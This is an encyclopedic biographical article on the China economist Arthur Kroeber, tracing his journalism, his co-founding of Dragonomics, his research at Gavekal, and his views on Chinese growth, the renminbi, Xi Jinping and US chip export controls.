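# Arthur Kroeber: from journalist in Asia to head of research at Gavekal

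## His career as institutions record it

Arthur Kroeber is an American analyst of China's economy. He worked as a journalist in Asia for about fifteen years, co-founded the research firm Dragonomics in Beijing in 2002, and is now head of research at Gavekal, the Hong Kong financial services firm that merged with Dragonomics. Much of his writing concerns Chinese growth, including labour, consumption, the currency and the stock market. He also takes part in the debate over whether the United States should keep advanced technology from China. In the 2025 interview *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him for more than two hours about electric cars, debt, chips and artificial intelligence. Kroeber argued that American restrictions had pushed Beijing to work harder at making the restricted technologies itself. The latest publication listed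 in *Arthur Kroeber*, a profile by the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, is a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Dan Wang, a former technology analyst at his firm.

Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. The American controls discussed here cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, cheap credit, infrastructure or protection. Export controls can encourage industrial policy, since a government that cannot buy a technology has more reason to pay for making it at home.

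Kroeber earns his living by selling research. Independent research firms such as Gavekal sell economic analysis by subscription to investors, companies and governments. Clients pay for reports and for access to the people who write them, which at Gavekal means conferences, webinars and face-to-face meetings, according to the firm's *About* page. Kroeber advises financial, corporate and government clients on economic and political developments in China, according to *The author*, a page on his book's website. "Independent" usually means that the firm does not belong to an investment bank, whose analysts write about securities that their colleagues are trying to sell. The word fits Gavekal a little loosely, because the firm also manages money and sells investment products and so has a stake in some of the markets its analysts cover.

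Almost everything on record about his career comes from short biographies that employers, universities and conference hosts have put online. The subject usually supplies the text. HuffPost's *Arthur Kroeber* shares whole sentences with an old Brookings Institution biography reproduced in Coursalytics' *Arthur Kroeber*, a page on a site about executive courses, so where those two agree they count as one source. Such biographies are decent evidence for posts and dates, especially when an institution is describing its own staff, but poor evidence for his influence or the quality of his judgement. Gavekal's description of his book *China's Economy* as "a widely used textbook and reference work" may well be true, but Gavekal has an interest in promoting him because it sells his research.

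### Journalism, 1987 to 2002

Kroeber took his degree at Harvard in 1984, in comparative religion. NYU Stern's *Arthur Kroeber*, his faculty page at New York University's business school, lists no other degree, so he seems to have learned his economics on the job. He first went to China a year after graduating. (Patel had the year as 1980, and Kroeber corrected him to 1985.)

He began working as a journalist in Asia in 1987. That year appears in *Arthur Kroeber*, a speaker-booking agency's page (China Speakers Bureau), and in an interview of the same title for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing (Nunlist, 2016). It also fits the "fifteen years" before 2002 in nearly every other biography. The biographies leave out what he did between 1985 and 1987.

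The pages differ on which countries he reported from. Gavekal's *Arthur Kroeber* lists China, India, Pakistan and other Asian countries. HuffPost and ChinaFile, Asia Society's online magazine about China, list China, Taiwan and India. NYU Stern and the 21st Century China Center list China and South Asia. These lists are compatible, and all of them include China and either India or South Asia, which also covers Pakistan. Taiwan has the weakest support, because HuffPost, Coursalytics and ChinaFile mention it in nearly the same sentence.

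According to China Speakers Bureau, Kroeber was a correspondent for the Economist Intelligence Unit from 1992 to 2002, covering China and South Asia, and wrote many research reports on China and India. The Economist Intelligence Unit is a sister business of *The Economist* that sells country reports and forecasts, mostly to companies, banks and governments. The agency's page is the only source for this claim, but it is plausible. The region matches what the two universities have, and Gavekal describes him in this period as a "freelance journalist and economic analyst", which is compatible with a standing arrangement with one client. If the claim is right, Kroeber had already spent ten years writing economic analysis for paying clients when he started a company to do the same, so the move from journalist to research entrepreneur was a smaller change than it sounds.

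The biographies list *The Economist*, the *Far Eastern Economic Review* (a Hong Kong news magazine), *Fortune*, *Wired* and *Foreign Policy* among the publications he wrote for, but give no article titles or dates, and some of the pieces may well come from after 2002. *The Economist* prints its articles without bylines. His signed work from before 2002 is hard to find online, and the selection of recent publications on his book's website goes back only to December 2008. The later biographies are good enough to place him in Asia as a working journalist from 1987 to 2002, but there is very little evidence of what he thought about China in those years.

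### Dragonomics and Joe Studwell

Dragonomics grew up around an older journal, the *China Economic Quarterly*, which Joe Studwell started in 1997. Studwell is a British journalist later known for the book *How Asia Works*. ChinaFile's *China Economic Quarterly* describes a 52-page issue with an analysis of the latest economic data, one long research article and several short pieces on sectors, companies and people, for business leaders, diplomats and academics. Studwell had written for many of the same outlets as Kroeber. Devex's *Joe Studwell*, a profile on a website for development professionals, lists the Economist Intelligence Unit, *The Economist*, the *Financial Times* and the *Far Eastern Economic Review*.

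The firm followed in Beijing in 2002. It sold research and consulting to corporations and financial institutions, and later also published the journal. A journal like this brings in subscriptions and lets companies see how the analysts think before buying anything larger.

NYU Stern, the 21st Century China Center and the short biography on Gavekal's *About* page call Kroeber the founder of Dragonomics and don't mention Studwell. The longer biography on the same page says he "co-founded" it, as does Nunlist, and the website of Kroeber's own book says he "helped establish" it. Africa in the World's *Joe Studwell*, on the website for Studwell's latest book, calls Studwell a co-founder, and Devex calls him "a founder and director". Co-founder is clearly the better description of Kroeber, because the two men's biographies support each other and writers of one-line profiles are more likely to leave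 out a partner than to invent one. None of these texts explains how the two divided the ownership or the work.

Studwell edited the *Quarterly* until 2007, according to Devex, and Kroeber edited it through 2017, according to Gavekal. Kroeber presumably took over when Studwell stopped, though the biographies don't give his starting year.

### The merger with Gavekal

Gavekal was a few years old when Dragonomics began. Louis-Vincent Gave, his father Charles and the economic journalist Anatole Kaletsky had set it up to advise investors, expecting Asia to matter more and more to the world economy. The firm moved its headquarters to Hong Kong in 2002, the year Kroeber and Studwell started Dragonomics in Beijing.

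Gavekal's *About* page gives two dates for the merger of Dragonomics and Gavekal. According to Kroeber's short biography there, the firms merged in 2007, and he has overseen all of Gavekal's research since 2011. The longer version just below dates the merger to 2011. Gavekal Dragonomics, the page that introduces the China team, also gives 2007, but it repeats the short biography word for word, so it is not independent evidence for that date.

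The evidence for 2011 is stronger. Nunlist gave that year in 2016, when the event was fairly recent. The biographies of Kroeber's colleagues also support it indirectly. Pierre Gave, another partner, ran Gavekal's daily research operations until 2011, and Andrew Batson, who now manages the China team, arrived from *The Wall Street Journal* that year. The change in research management and the arrival of a senior China writer in the same year suggest that Gavekal had just absorbed a China firm. Dates on Gavekal's page are also generally unreliable. Between them, the biographies of Louis-Vincent and Charles Gave give 1998, 1999 and 2000 as the year Gavekal itself was launched.

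The 2007 date may be a mistake, or it may refer to an earlier, looser tie between the firms. The second explanation is a guess, but the wording of the short biography allows it, and Studwell's editorship ended that same year. The sources agree that Kroeber became head of research for the whole company in 2011.

Kroeber also has the title "founding partner". He did not help launch Gavekal, so the title must refer either to Dragonomics or to the partnership formed by the merger.

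The job he took in 2011 covers much more than China, and other people run parts of it. Batson directs the China research, and Simon Pritchard oversees the output of the global service. Gavekal Dragonomics lists eight people on its China page, including Kroeber. Together they cover the wider economy, consumers, companies and trade, finance, property and technology. Tilly Zhang, the technology analyst, joined in 2023 after seven years at Gavekal Fathom China, where she followed semiconductors. A report on Chinese chips under the firm's name may therefore owe little to Kroeber directly, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his opinion without checking who signed it.

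Several others at Gavekal also came from journalism. Kaletsky spent thirty years at the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and the London *Times*. Pritchard worked for Bloomberg News and the *South China Morning Post*, and Christopher Beddor, who helps shape the China research, wrote opinion columns for Reuters. Gavekal seems to like people who can explain an economy in plain prose to a busy reader, and Kroeber had years of practice at that from the *Quarterly*.

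### Brookings, Columbia, NYU and the move to New York

Alongside his work at the firm, Kroeber has held part-time posts at a think tank and two universities. A nonresident fellow writes and speaks under a think tank's name while working elsewhere. An adjunct professor teaches a course or two on contract, without tenure and usually without any duty to do research. Institutions give these posts to practitioners for their experience, and do not test their published research the way a university does before it grants tenure. The posts are therefore some evidence of Kroeber's standing, but not much evidence of whether his views are right.

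The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, made him a nonresident senior fellow of the Brookings-Tsinghua Center, its joint centre with Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to HuffPost, his research there dealt with China's engagement with global economic institutions. He was publishing through Brookings by April 2013, when it issued his paper on China's currency and financial reform, and still was in February 2016. The fellowship has since ended. Brookings' own page, *Arthur R. Kroeber*, lists him as a "former Brookings expert" who "was" a nonresident senior fellow, but gives no end date. Gavekal and NYU Stern still list the fellowship as current. ChinaFile's February 2024 biography leaves it out, so it had probably lapsed by then.

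Kroeber's title at Columbia University was Adjunct Associate Professor of International and Public Affairs, according to a copy of his Columbia biography on Coursalytics. The biography describes his 2016 book as forthcoming, so he already held the post before the book came out. NYU Stern still lists him at Columbia, while ChinaFile and the 21st Century China Center mention only NYU. He most likely no longer teaches at Columbia, but this is an inference from those two omissions, with no plain statement like the one from Brookings to confirm it.

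Kroeber is an adjunct professor of economics at NYU Stern, which dates his appointment to 2018. He told Patel he had taught an executive MBA course there for "three or four years before COVID", which would put the start in 2016 or 2017. The school's date is safer because he was speaking from memory and the school was describing its own faculty. He also spoke of the course in the past tense, although the more recent biographies still list the post as current.

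Gavekal also lists him as belonging to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York organisation that promotes exchange between the two countries, and to the Council on Foreign Relations. Both groups bring him together with officials, executives and scholars who work on American policy towards China, but membership does not commit him to a position on that policy.

Kroeber gradually moved from Beijing to New York during these years. According to HuffPost, he had lived in Beijing since 2002. By 2016 his book's website listed him in both cities, and Gavekal still says he divides his time between them. He gave Dwarkesh a fuller and more recent account, saying that he lived in China more or less full time until 2015, then split his time about equally, and now lives mainly in New York. He stopped living in China full time about three years before the first Trump administration began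 its trade war, and he followed that dispute and the later chip controls increasingly from the United States.

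## What he wrote on China's economy and technology, 2002 to 2020

Kroeber was writing about Chinese technology eleven years before the first Trump administration began its trade war. In *China's Push to Innovate in Information Technology*, Kroeber (2007) reported that exports of electronics, communications equipment and other goods that Chinese customs classed as high-tech had grown from $19 billion in 1996 to $180 billion in 2004. That year China also overtook the United States as the largest exporter of information-technology goods.

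Export totals can overstate a country's technological ability, because a laptop shipped from China counts at its full value even if the processor and the brand are foreign. Kroeber's chapter appeared in a book on Chinese research that Linda Jakobson, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, wrote with five specialists based in China. Jakobson presented the book in Washington that May. She said that firms under foreign or Taiwanese ownership produced 88 per cent of China's high-tech exports, according to the Brookings transcript, *Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (2007). If that share held for 2004, mainland firms accounted for only about $22 billion of the $180 billion. She called China a borrower of technology and thought it very unlikely to build a strong national system of innovation within fifteen or even twenty years, because of its rote teaching, meddling officials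 and weak patent protection. But she expected groundbreaking work in a few fields, including IT, within perhaps six or seven years.

In a 2013 paper on the currency, Kroeber described China as a typical catch-up economy, still a long way from the technological frontier. Jakobson had said something similar, but her verdict can't be taken as his, because he does not speak in the transcript and she does not mention him by name.

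### Young workers, wages and inflation

China's economic statistics are poor, and Kroeber's way of coping with them is easiest to see in his 2010 essay *The end of surplus labor*. Economists at the time wanted China to "rebalance", or depend less on investment and more on household consumption. Foreign analysts tended to look to a stronger currency to achieve this, while Kroeber (2010) started from the supply of young people.

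He took the theory from Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had built on the work of the British economist Arthur Lewis. In a poor country that is industrialising, factories can hire from a huge pool of farm workers without raising real wages much. When the pool runs low, real wages have to rise. Britain reached this "Lewis turning point" around 1840 and Japan around 1960. Cai thought China was about to reach it. Chinese policymakers discussed the idea at length and decided he was wrong, or at least too early.

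Kroeber thought that counting the surplus workers on Chinese farms, which would have tested Cai's claim directly, was a "fruitless task" with the data available. He counted young people instead, because they were more willing to move. More than 20 per cent of rural people aged 17 to 20 migrated, against less than 10 per cent of those over 35. The US Census Bureau had just revised its estimate of China's age structure, and on the new figures the number of people aged 15 to 24 would fall by a third, from 227 million in 2010 to 150 million in 2024. China as a whole would not run out of workers, since the working-age population would keep growing until about 2015. But employers were used to hiring young people cheaply and replacing them at will, and young workers would soon cost more.

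Kroeber then asked why Chinese households bought so little. Their consumption had dropped from 46 per cent of GDP in 2000 to 35 per cent in 2008. Household income was also falling as a share of GDP, because wages were rising by about 8 per cent a year in an economy growing by nearly 10. Some economists thought instead that families were saving more because the state's safety net was so patchy, but Bai Chong'en and Qian Zhengjie, of Tsinghua University, had found that household saving stayed at 15 to 17 per cent of GDP from 2000 to 2007. About two-thirds of the fall in labour's share of income came from the shift out of farming, where labour gets around 90 per cent of the income, into industry, where it typically gets less than half. Much of the rest came from state firms, which had laid off workers in large numbers. In many industries, a few state firms had also divided the market and were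 collecting monopoly profits.

Kroeber wanted Beijing to break up those monopolies, but doubted whether "a government increasingly beholden to big state enterprises and crony-capitalist tycoons" could do it. He expected consumption to recover anyway, because scarcer labour would make wages rise faster than productivity and give households a larger share of national income. He also expected higher inflation, and advised the government to tolerate it. Japan and South Korea had each grown at 8 to 9 per cent a year for about fifteen years with inflation of 5 to 6 per cent. He forecast that China would average 8.0 per cent growth and 4.5 per cent inflation from 2010 to 2020.

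The growth forecast was fairly good and the inflation forecast was poor. On China's official figures, growth averaged a little over 7 per cent (closer to 8 excluding 2020, the first year of the pandemic), but consumer prices rose by only about 2.5 per cent a year. Wages did go up. Li's *The End of Cheap Chinese Labor* gives an urban wage of 37,147 yuan for 2010, about a quarter above the official 2008 figure Kroeber had quoted, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted reports that Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, was raising pay and struggling to recruit. But higher wages raised prices less than he expected, which he might have foreseen from his own evidence. Between early 2003 and early 2008, annual growth in manufacturers' unit labour costs had risen by twelve percentage points, and inflation in manufactured goods by only four.

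Not everyone accepted that the rural labour surplus had gone, either. *The Puzzle of Migrant Labour Shortage and Rural Labour Surplus in China* calls the literature inconclusive and refers to estimates that a considerable pool of unskilled rural workers was still available. Kroeber could have answered that his argument depended much more on how many people were young enough to leave the village than on how many were underemployed there.

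### The renminbi and the East Asian model

Kroeber usually compares China with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Scholars call these places developmental states, because their governments used industrial policy to catch up with richer countries. In 2011 he contributed "Developmental Dreams: Policy and Reality in China's Economic Reforms" to *Beyond the Middle Kingdom*, a volume in which Kennedy, Pearson and colleagues compared Chinese capitalism with other varieties. Two years later, in a paper on China's currency, he compared China's financial system with those of the developmental states.

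After the 2008 financial crisis, China's central bank began to promote the renminbi abroad. Kroeber (2013) argued in *中国的全球货币*, the Chinese edition of his Brookings paper, that the purpose was mainly domestic. He thought reformers at the central bank wanted a renminbi market in Hong Kong that they could use to undermine China's own financial controls. Many commentators had concluded instead that Beijing wanted to replace the dollar.

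Those controls depended on one another. The state kept deposit rates so low that savers earned nothing or lost money after inflation, which let banks lend at low rates, above all to state firms. It also held down the exchange rate, which helped exporters, most of them private or foreign. To keep the exchange rate down, the central bank had to buy dollars with renminbi. It then kept the extra renminbi from causing inflation by making banks hold reserves and bills that paid very little. The banks could afford this because they paid their depositors so little. Savers could not easily escape the low rates because the government restricted the movement of money abroad. Kroeber thought a similar strategy had served Japan and South Korea very well, but he argued that in China it was now squeezing household income and favouring heavy industry over services.

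In Hong Kong, buyers and sellers set the interest rate on renminbi bonds. The currency had few uses outside the mainland, so holders would look for ways to bring it back, and the more renminbi built up offshore, the harder it would be to keep out. Traders would exploit any gap between interest rates in Hong Kong and on the mainland until it closed, and the market would then be setting rates in both places.

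Kroeber admitted that this account of the motive took a good deal of guesswork, since the government had published no statement of its overall aims. He relied partly on what people in the market told him and partly on a 2010 speech by the central bank's governor, Zhou Xiaochuan. Zhou proposed a "pool" to hold speculative money, then recalled the small traders of the early reform years, who bought goods cheaply in one city and sold them for more in another. Zhou said nobody could stop the trains just to get rid of them. Kroeber took this as a discreet argument for letting prices converge, a clever reading that relies heavily on one speech. He also saw a weakness in the plan, which was that big state firms could borrow all they wanted from mainland banks and had little reason to issue bonds in Hong Kong. Renminbi deposits there peaked at 622 billion yuan in September 2011 and had shrunk by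 about a tenth six months later.

He forecast that over the next ten years the renminbi would become a significant currency for pricing trade and a minor reserve currency (one that central banks hold in modest amounts), with almost no chance of replacing the dollar. According to *China's Global Currency*, Brookings' English summary of the paper, Beijing would have had to give up control over credit, the exchange rate, capital flows and its own borrowing costs for the renminbi to play a larger role.

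The forecast was about right. In November 2015 the International Monetary Fund approved the renminbi as one of the world's leading currencies, which Kroeber discussed on ChinaFile. When The International Economy (2023) held a symposium on whether the world was moving away from the dollar, its introduction still gave China's capital controls as the obvious obstacle. But the forecast was fairly ordinary. In 2012 Eswar Prasad and Lei Ye had predicted in Brookings' *The Renminbi's Role in the Global Monetary System* that the currency would erode the dollar's dominance without ending it. Kroeber's more original claim was about the reformers' scheme, and ten years on the controls they had hoped to wear down were still in place.

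The currency paper's bibliography includes three research notes that Kroeber's firm wrote for clients, including his own on an interest-rate cut, dated 8 June 2012. He also cites interviews with a currency strategist at an international bank in Hong Kong and an executive at a Chinese state company. His public papers therefore grew out of his commercial work, only a small part of which is public. The selection on *The author* has eleven items from a little over seven years, when he was also running a research department and editing a quarterly. Essays and policy papers are good evidence of how he reasons, because he had room to set out each step, but weaker evidence of how often he is right. His record on the frequent forecasts that investors pay for, about growth, interest rates and the currency, might be better or worse than the two forecasts here suggest.

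### Xi Jinping's government

At the end of 2014, when foreign commentary on China was gloomy, Kroeber (2014) wrote in *Our Country, Your Problem* that Xi Jinping had a stronger record over the previous two years than any other major leader. The economy was growing by 7.3 per cent. The leadership had approved the largest fiscal reform in twenty years, investors in Shanghai and Hong Kong could now buy shares in each other's markets, and Beijing had signed a climate agreement with Washington.

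He gave two explanations for the gloom. First, foreigners judged reform by what it did for financial markets and foreign companies, whereas Xi wanted to remake the whole system of government and wanted Chinese firms to get most of the economic benefit. Kroeber saw the anti-corruption campaign as an early step in rebuilding institutions, like similar drives under Park Chung-hee in South Korea and Chiang Ching-kuo in Taiwan. Second, foreigners thought the Communist Party was illegitimate and therefore fragile, so they saw every problem, from pollution to slower growth, as the start of a collapse. Kroeber answered that the Party had earned legitimacy by raising living standards, providing public services and keeping order while mostly leaving people alone in their daily lives.

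Kroeber wrote that China could never be "a global technological leader or anything close to it" while the government kept such tight control over the flow of information. He thought the leadership had decided to accept that limit.

ChinaFile reprinted the essay as *Here Is Xi's China: Get Used To It* and then published replies in *Just How Successful Is Xi Jinping?* (2014). One respondent thought Kroeber had buried his most important point halfway down. This writer objected that the Chinese government had made no such bargain, because it fervently believed that it had to innovate and was spending heavily on trying. The writer also compared the system to a performance-enhancing drug, which brings success while it damages the body. Another respondent called the regime's strength a snapshot and thought that Xi was achieving it in a way that would make the regime fragile later.

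Kroeber has been right about the regime so far. He held to his view in March 2015, when the political scientist David Shambaugh wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the endgame of Communist rule had begun. Zhao and Kroeber (2015) were among those who replied, and Kroeber disagreed. The Party is still in power, though this does not settle the argument about long-run damage. The sentence about technology now looks wrong. Beijing never relaxed its control of information, and by 2025 Kroeber was explaining China's technological strength in "The Real China Model", his *Foreign Affairs* essay with Dan Wang. The respondent who pointed to the money going into research recognized something Kroeber underrated.

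### *China's Economy*

Kroeber (2016) wrote *China's economy*, published by Oxford University Press, for people with no background in the subject. Its chapters cover farming, industry, cities, infrastructure, state and private companies, finance, the labour market, inequality and corruption. The book starts with Deng Xiaoping, who put development first and political reform a distant second, if it came at all.

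Kroeber's account of China's growth starts with farm reform. The government broke up the collective farms and let families work the land for themselves, which he regards as the most important single cause of the fall in poverty from 84 per cent of the population in 1981 to 6 per cent in 2011. In industry, China borrowed from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, though the United States had far less influence over its policies than over theirs. He describes the political system as authoritarian and bureaucratic but also decentralised. According to a reader's summary on Upcarta, China had bad examples to learn from as well as good ones.

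That account explains fast growth, but Kroeber did not expect the growth to continue unchanged. The last two chapters of *China's Economy* cover the need for more efficient growth and China's increasing weight in the world. His concern with efficiency appears in his earlier work too. In 2010 he blamed state monopolies for holding down household income, and in the currency paper he wrote that big state firms probably earned low returns on their capital. He added that fast growth might require the government to restructure and privatise these firms, which he thought would be very hard politically.

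He worried less about debt than many writers did, and in the book he treats fears of a property crash as exaggerated. The currency paper gives part of the reasoning. China's foreign debt was less than 10 per cent of GDP, so there was little danger of the kind of panic among foreign lenders that has brought down many developing economies. He saw the risk in domestic loans to local governments and their companies, secured by land at inflated prices. He warned that if a badly timed reform made the banks stop renewing those loans, land values could collapse and damage the rest of the financial system.

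Reviewers liked the book. *The Economist* titled its review "Neither a bull nor a bear be", which fairly describes Kroeber's position that growth was slowing, predictions of collapse were overdone, and Xi's tightening hold on politics might cause economic trouble later. In Brazil, the economist Ladislau Dowbor thought the book exceptionally good and credited Kroeber with cultural familiarity, gained from living in China, as well as technical knowledge. Brødsgaard (2016) reviewed it for the *Copenhagen Journal of Asian Studies* in *Arthur R. Kroeber. China's Economy*. A Persian translation, *آن سوی دیوار*, appeared in Tehran in 2018. The replies to the 2014 essay criticized Kroeber's outlook more severely, and their criticism also applies to the book, because a guide that treats one-party rule mainly as a setting for economic policy can easily understate what censorship does to a society over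 decades.

The second edition of *China's Economy* came out in 2020. According to the publisher's description, Kroeber revised the whole text and added a long discussion of how the strategic rivalry between the United States and China began and developed. It covers Donald Trump's trade war and what the publisher calls the race for technological supremacy. Seven years earlier, in the currency paper, Kroeber had written that the American lead in technology was quite unshaken.

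## How technology competition became his subject, 2016 to 2026

### Dan Wang and Gavekal Technologies

Before the trade war began, Kroeber decided that Chinese technology needed its own analyst. In 2016 he had lunch in New York with Dan Wang, who had studied philosophy and worked in Silicon Valley, and later gave him the job. Wang (2025) tells the story in the acknowledgments of his book *Breakneck* and writes that he had no idea the assignment would lead to an adventure in Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai. Wang was the technology analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics from 2017 to 2023, according to *Dan Wang*, his profile at the Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank he later joined.

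The dates suggest that Kroeber was reacting to Chinese rather than American policy. In 2015 Beijing had published Made in China 2025, a plan to lead the world in ten industries, including semiconductors, energy and industrial automation. Washington's campaign against Chinese technology companies began in earnest only in 2018, when it cut off ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, and Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker. It sanctioned Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, in 2020. The restrictions and their effect on Chinese companies became a large part of Wang's work. Gavekal's clients presumably wanted to know which companies would lose suppliers and which would gain customers.

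Another part of the group, Gavekal Fathom China, was already following chips. Laila Khawaja joined Fathom, which researched Chinese companies, when it opened in 2009, and led its Chips Watch series on semiconductors. That series grew into the chip coverage of a new service, Gavekal Technologies, according to her Gavekal staff page, *Laila Khawaja*. The new service probably began in late 2024 or early 2025. Gavekal says Khawaja spent fifteen years at Fathom before taking charge of it, and the earliest dated note under the new name is from 11 April 2025. Some older chip notes also carry the name, but the firm may have moved them over from Fathom.

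Gavekal Technologies first covered semiconductors and artificial intelligence, and has since added batteries, energy and biotechnology. By November 2025 Gavekal listed Kroeber among the service's authors. In 2026, after Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Kroeber appeared with Khawaja and the energy analyst AJ Cortese in the first of the service's monthly webinars. He and Khawaja published three notes together in November 2026. A good deal of his published work is now about technology, but he usually writes about it with a specialist, and an outsider can't tell which of them made a given judgement.

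### "The Real China Model"

Two years after Wang left the firm, he and Kroeber published *The Real China Model* in *Foreign Affairs* (Wang and Kroeber, 2025). They think China's industries succeeded mainly because the country had built what they call deep infrastructure, the physical systems and human skills that many industries can draw on. They also accept the usual account, in which Beijing chose certain industries, gave them hundreds of billions of dollars and helped Chinese firms to copy or steal foreign technology. They put the cost of support under Made in China 2025 at 1 to 2 per cent of GDP a year.

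Some of it is ordinary transport infrastructure. China's expressway network is twice as long as the American interstate system, and the country has more high-speed railway than the rest of the world combined.

The digital network was a bigger gamble, because many people in the 1990s expected the internet to weaken authoritarian governments. China's leaders thought a good network would help industry and also help them watch the public and shape its opinions. They connected almost the whole population while blocking much of the foreign internet. Chinese firms then helped pioneer the mobile internet, and Huawei became the leading maker of 5G equipment. Kroeber now counts this censored network among the reasons for China's success. The essay does not mention that in 2014 he saw censorship as an obstacle to technological leadership.

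Electricity matters most for the argument about AI, because data centres use so much of it. China has added the equivalent of Britain's power supply every year for twenty-five years, and it now generates more than the United States and the European Union combined. Electricity meets nearly 30 per cent of China's energy needs, compared with 22 per cent in the United States, and its use is growing by about 6 per cent a year, ten times the American rate. Wang and Kroeber attribute this expansion to officials dealing with power cuts in industrial zones and trying to free up railways busy carrying coal, rather than to a master plan. Cheap and plentiful power then made electric cars and fast trains practical, and Beijing came to see it as an advantage worth protecting.

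Process knowledge is the practical skill that workers and firms gain by making things, and it is hard to write down or transfer. China has more than 70 million industrial workers. One of them might assemble iPhones in Shenzhen one year and Huawei phones the next, then move on to drones or car batteries. Experienced workers keep finding small ways to make a product better or cheaper, and a company with a new product can hire thousands of them quickly. The authors think foreigners underestimate China partly because nobody can measure this skill. That also weakens their argument, since one can credit process knowledge with almost any success after the event.

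Their main example is a comparison of two phone companies. Xiaomi announced in 2021 that it would make electric cars, and by June 2025 one of its models had set a speed record for electric vehicles at the Nürburgring, a German racetrack. Apple was far richer, but gave up in 2024 after ten years. Wang and Kroeber blame the lack of a suitable energy system and manufacturing base in the United States. The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Apple's suppliers assemble its phones in China, as Wang and Kroeber's own example of the Shenzhen worker shows. Apple could have used many of the same factories and battery makers, so its failure may have had more to do with the company than with the United States.

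They are frank about the model's drawbacks. The chip industry has received over $100 billion in direct state support since 2014, and some of the projects were frauds. China has jailed more than a dozen senior people in the industry for corruption since 2022. Subsidies keep weak firms alive, so makers of solar panels and electric cars cut prices until hardly anyone earns a profit. The government heavily regulates services, which employ about 60 per cent of urban workers, so jobs are scarce and households are reluctant to spend. Factories therefore have to export more, and the trade surplus has reached almost a trillion dollars.

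In 2010 Kroeber had expected consumption to recover. Here the authors write that Beijing seems willing to accept weak consumption because it cares more about self-sufficiency and technology than about fast growth. They expect China to manage the damage. The government has started to withdraw subsidies, and the number of electric-car makers fell from 57 in 2022 to 49. They also doubt that other countries can find affordable substitutes for Chinese goods, and note that Chinese companies can avoid tariffs by assembling their products abroad.

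### Why they doubt the sanctions, and what they would do instead

Wang and Kroeber judge the American restrictions by what happened to Chinese companies. ZTE and Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed in 2018. Huawei was badly hurt after 2019, but its revenue had recovered by 2024, and it had spent billions on replacing American chips. SMIC doubled its revenue and learned to make seven-nanometre chips, which many people had thought unlikely once it was under sanctions. DeepSeek, an AI company, produced a reasoning model that only a few Silicon Valley firms could match. Wang and Kroeber think the restrictions gave China a "Sputnik moment", a shock that spurs a country to catch up, as the first Soviet satellite spurred the United States.

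Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Sanctions can raise a chipmaker's revenue by driving Chinese customers to it, even if its chips are worse than the foreign ones they used to buy. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against drawing conclusions about controls from a few anecdotes. The effect of controls depends on the state of the market, how complex the technology is and how advanced the target country already was. It also depends on what would have happened without them, which a list of surviving companies can't show. SMIC might have gone well beyond seven nanometres if it had been free to buy the best machines.

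DeepSeek is also an awkward example because, although it had built a very good model under the American controls, a boom in Chinese AI was making Chinese companies want more American chips. In April 2025, four months before the essay came out, Khawaja reported for Gavekal that Chinese companies were ordering more of Nvidia's H20 chips to meet the surge in demand for AI. Nvidia sold the H20 in China because the chip complied with the controls.

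The authors advise Washington to put less effort into holding China back and more into its own deep infrastructure. Their top priority is a bigger electricity system that uses nuclear power, gas and renewables, with more batteries and high-voltage lines. They would also drop Trump's tariffs, make building permits easier to get and pay generously for basic research. They would let companies recruit abroad, because foreigners now hold much of the process knowledge that America needs. They also want American politicians to accept some waste and failure as part of building new industries.

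Gavekal's later research supports the emphasis on electric power. Cortese wrote in 2026 that electricity shortages could significantly slow the construction of American data centres by 2028, and an unsigned Gavekal brief argued that a permitting bill before the Senate would remove an important constraint on AI and manufacturing. Neither note tests whether better infrastructure would do more than export controls to preserve the American lead, and the United States could pursue both.

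### Wu Jieh-min's reply

*Foreign Affairs* printed a reply, *The Dark Side of China's Success* (Wu Jieh-min, 2026), in its January/February 2026 issue. Wu, a sociologist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, accepted the original article's account of China's industrial strength but thought it left out the political system behind that strength. Wu wrote that process knowledge "came at an enormous social cost". Chinese factories had relied on migrants who lacked full citizens' rights, and the state had helped employers keep much of the value those workers produced.

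Wu also rejected the advice to Washington. He argued that the United States would have to hold down consumption, subsidise business on a huge scale, tolerate waste and let the state direct investment to get China's results. He defended permitting rules as a way to hold government to account and protect individual rights. He thought the United States should rely on its open society, its capital markets and its allies' factories.

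His criticism of the history is fair. Kroeber knew the subject well from his 2010 essay, yet workers appear in the 2025 essay almost entirely as a source of skill. His criticism of the advice is less fair. Wang and Kroeber say that Washington should not copy Beijing's "massive and often wasteful investments", and most of what they recommend, such as power lines, research grants and immigration, is compatible with democracy. They compare these measures to the railways and highways that the United States built in earlier centuries. The two sides do disagree about permits, because a faster process usually gives local people less chance to object. The magazine printed no answer from Wang or Kroeber with the letter.

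### The 50 per cent rule

Six weeks after the essay appeared, the United States greatly extended the kind of control it criticised. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. The restrictions used to exclude subsidiaries of companies on the list unless the subsidiaries were listed too. On 29 September 2025 the department extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. Orrick's *BIS Expands End User Export Controls with 50% Rule* (2025), a law firm's briefing, noted that the change would affect trade with China most, because a disproportionate share of the restricted parties are based there.

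Kroeber discussed the rule in a note to clients, which the *South China Morning Post* quoted. He thought it would increase the number of companies under sanctions, "probably by thousands or tens of thousands", although officials had presented the change as technical. Exporters would have to investigate who owned many of their customers. He also linked the rule to the Dutch government's seizure of the chip firm Nexperia on 30 September. Nexperia's majority owner was Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and Kroeber said the Dutch had to step in to protect Nexperia's access to the American market.

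The rule would have threatened Nexperia. But the Dutch government took control of the company only one day after Washington announced the rule, which is very fast for such a step. The Dutch must have known the rule was coming or had other reasons as well.

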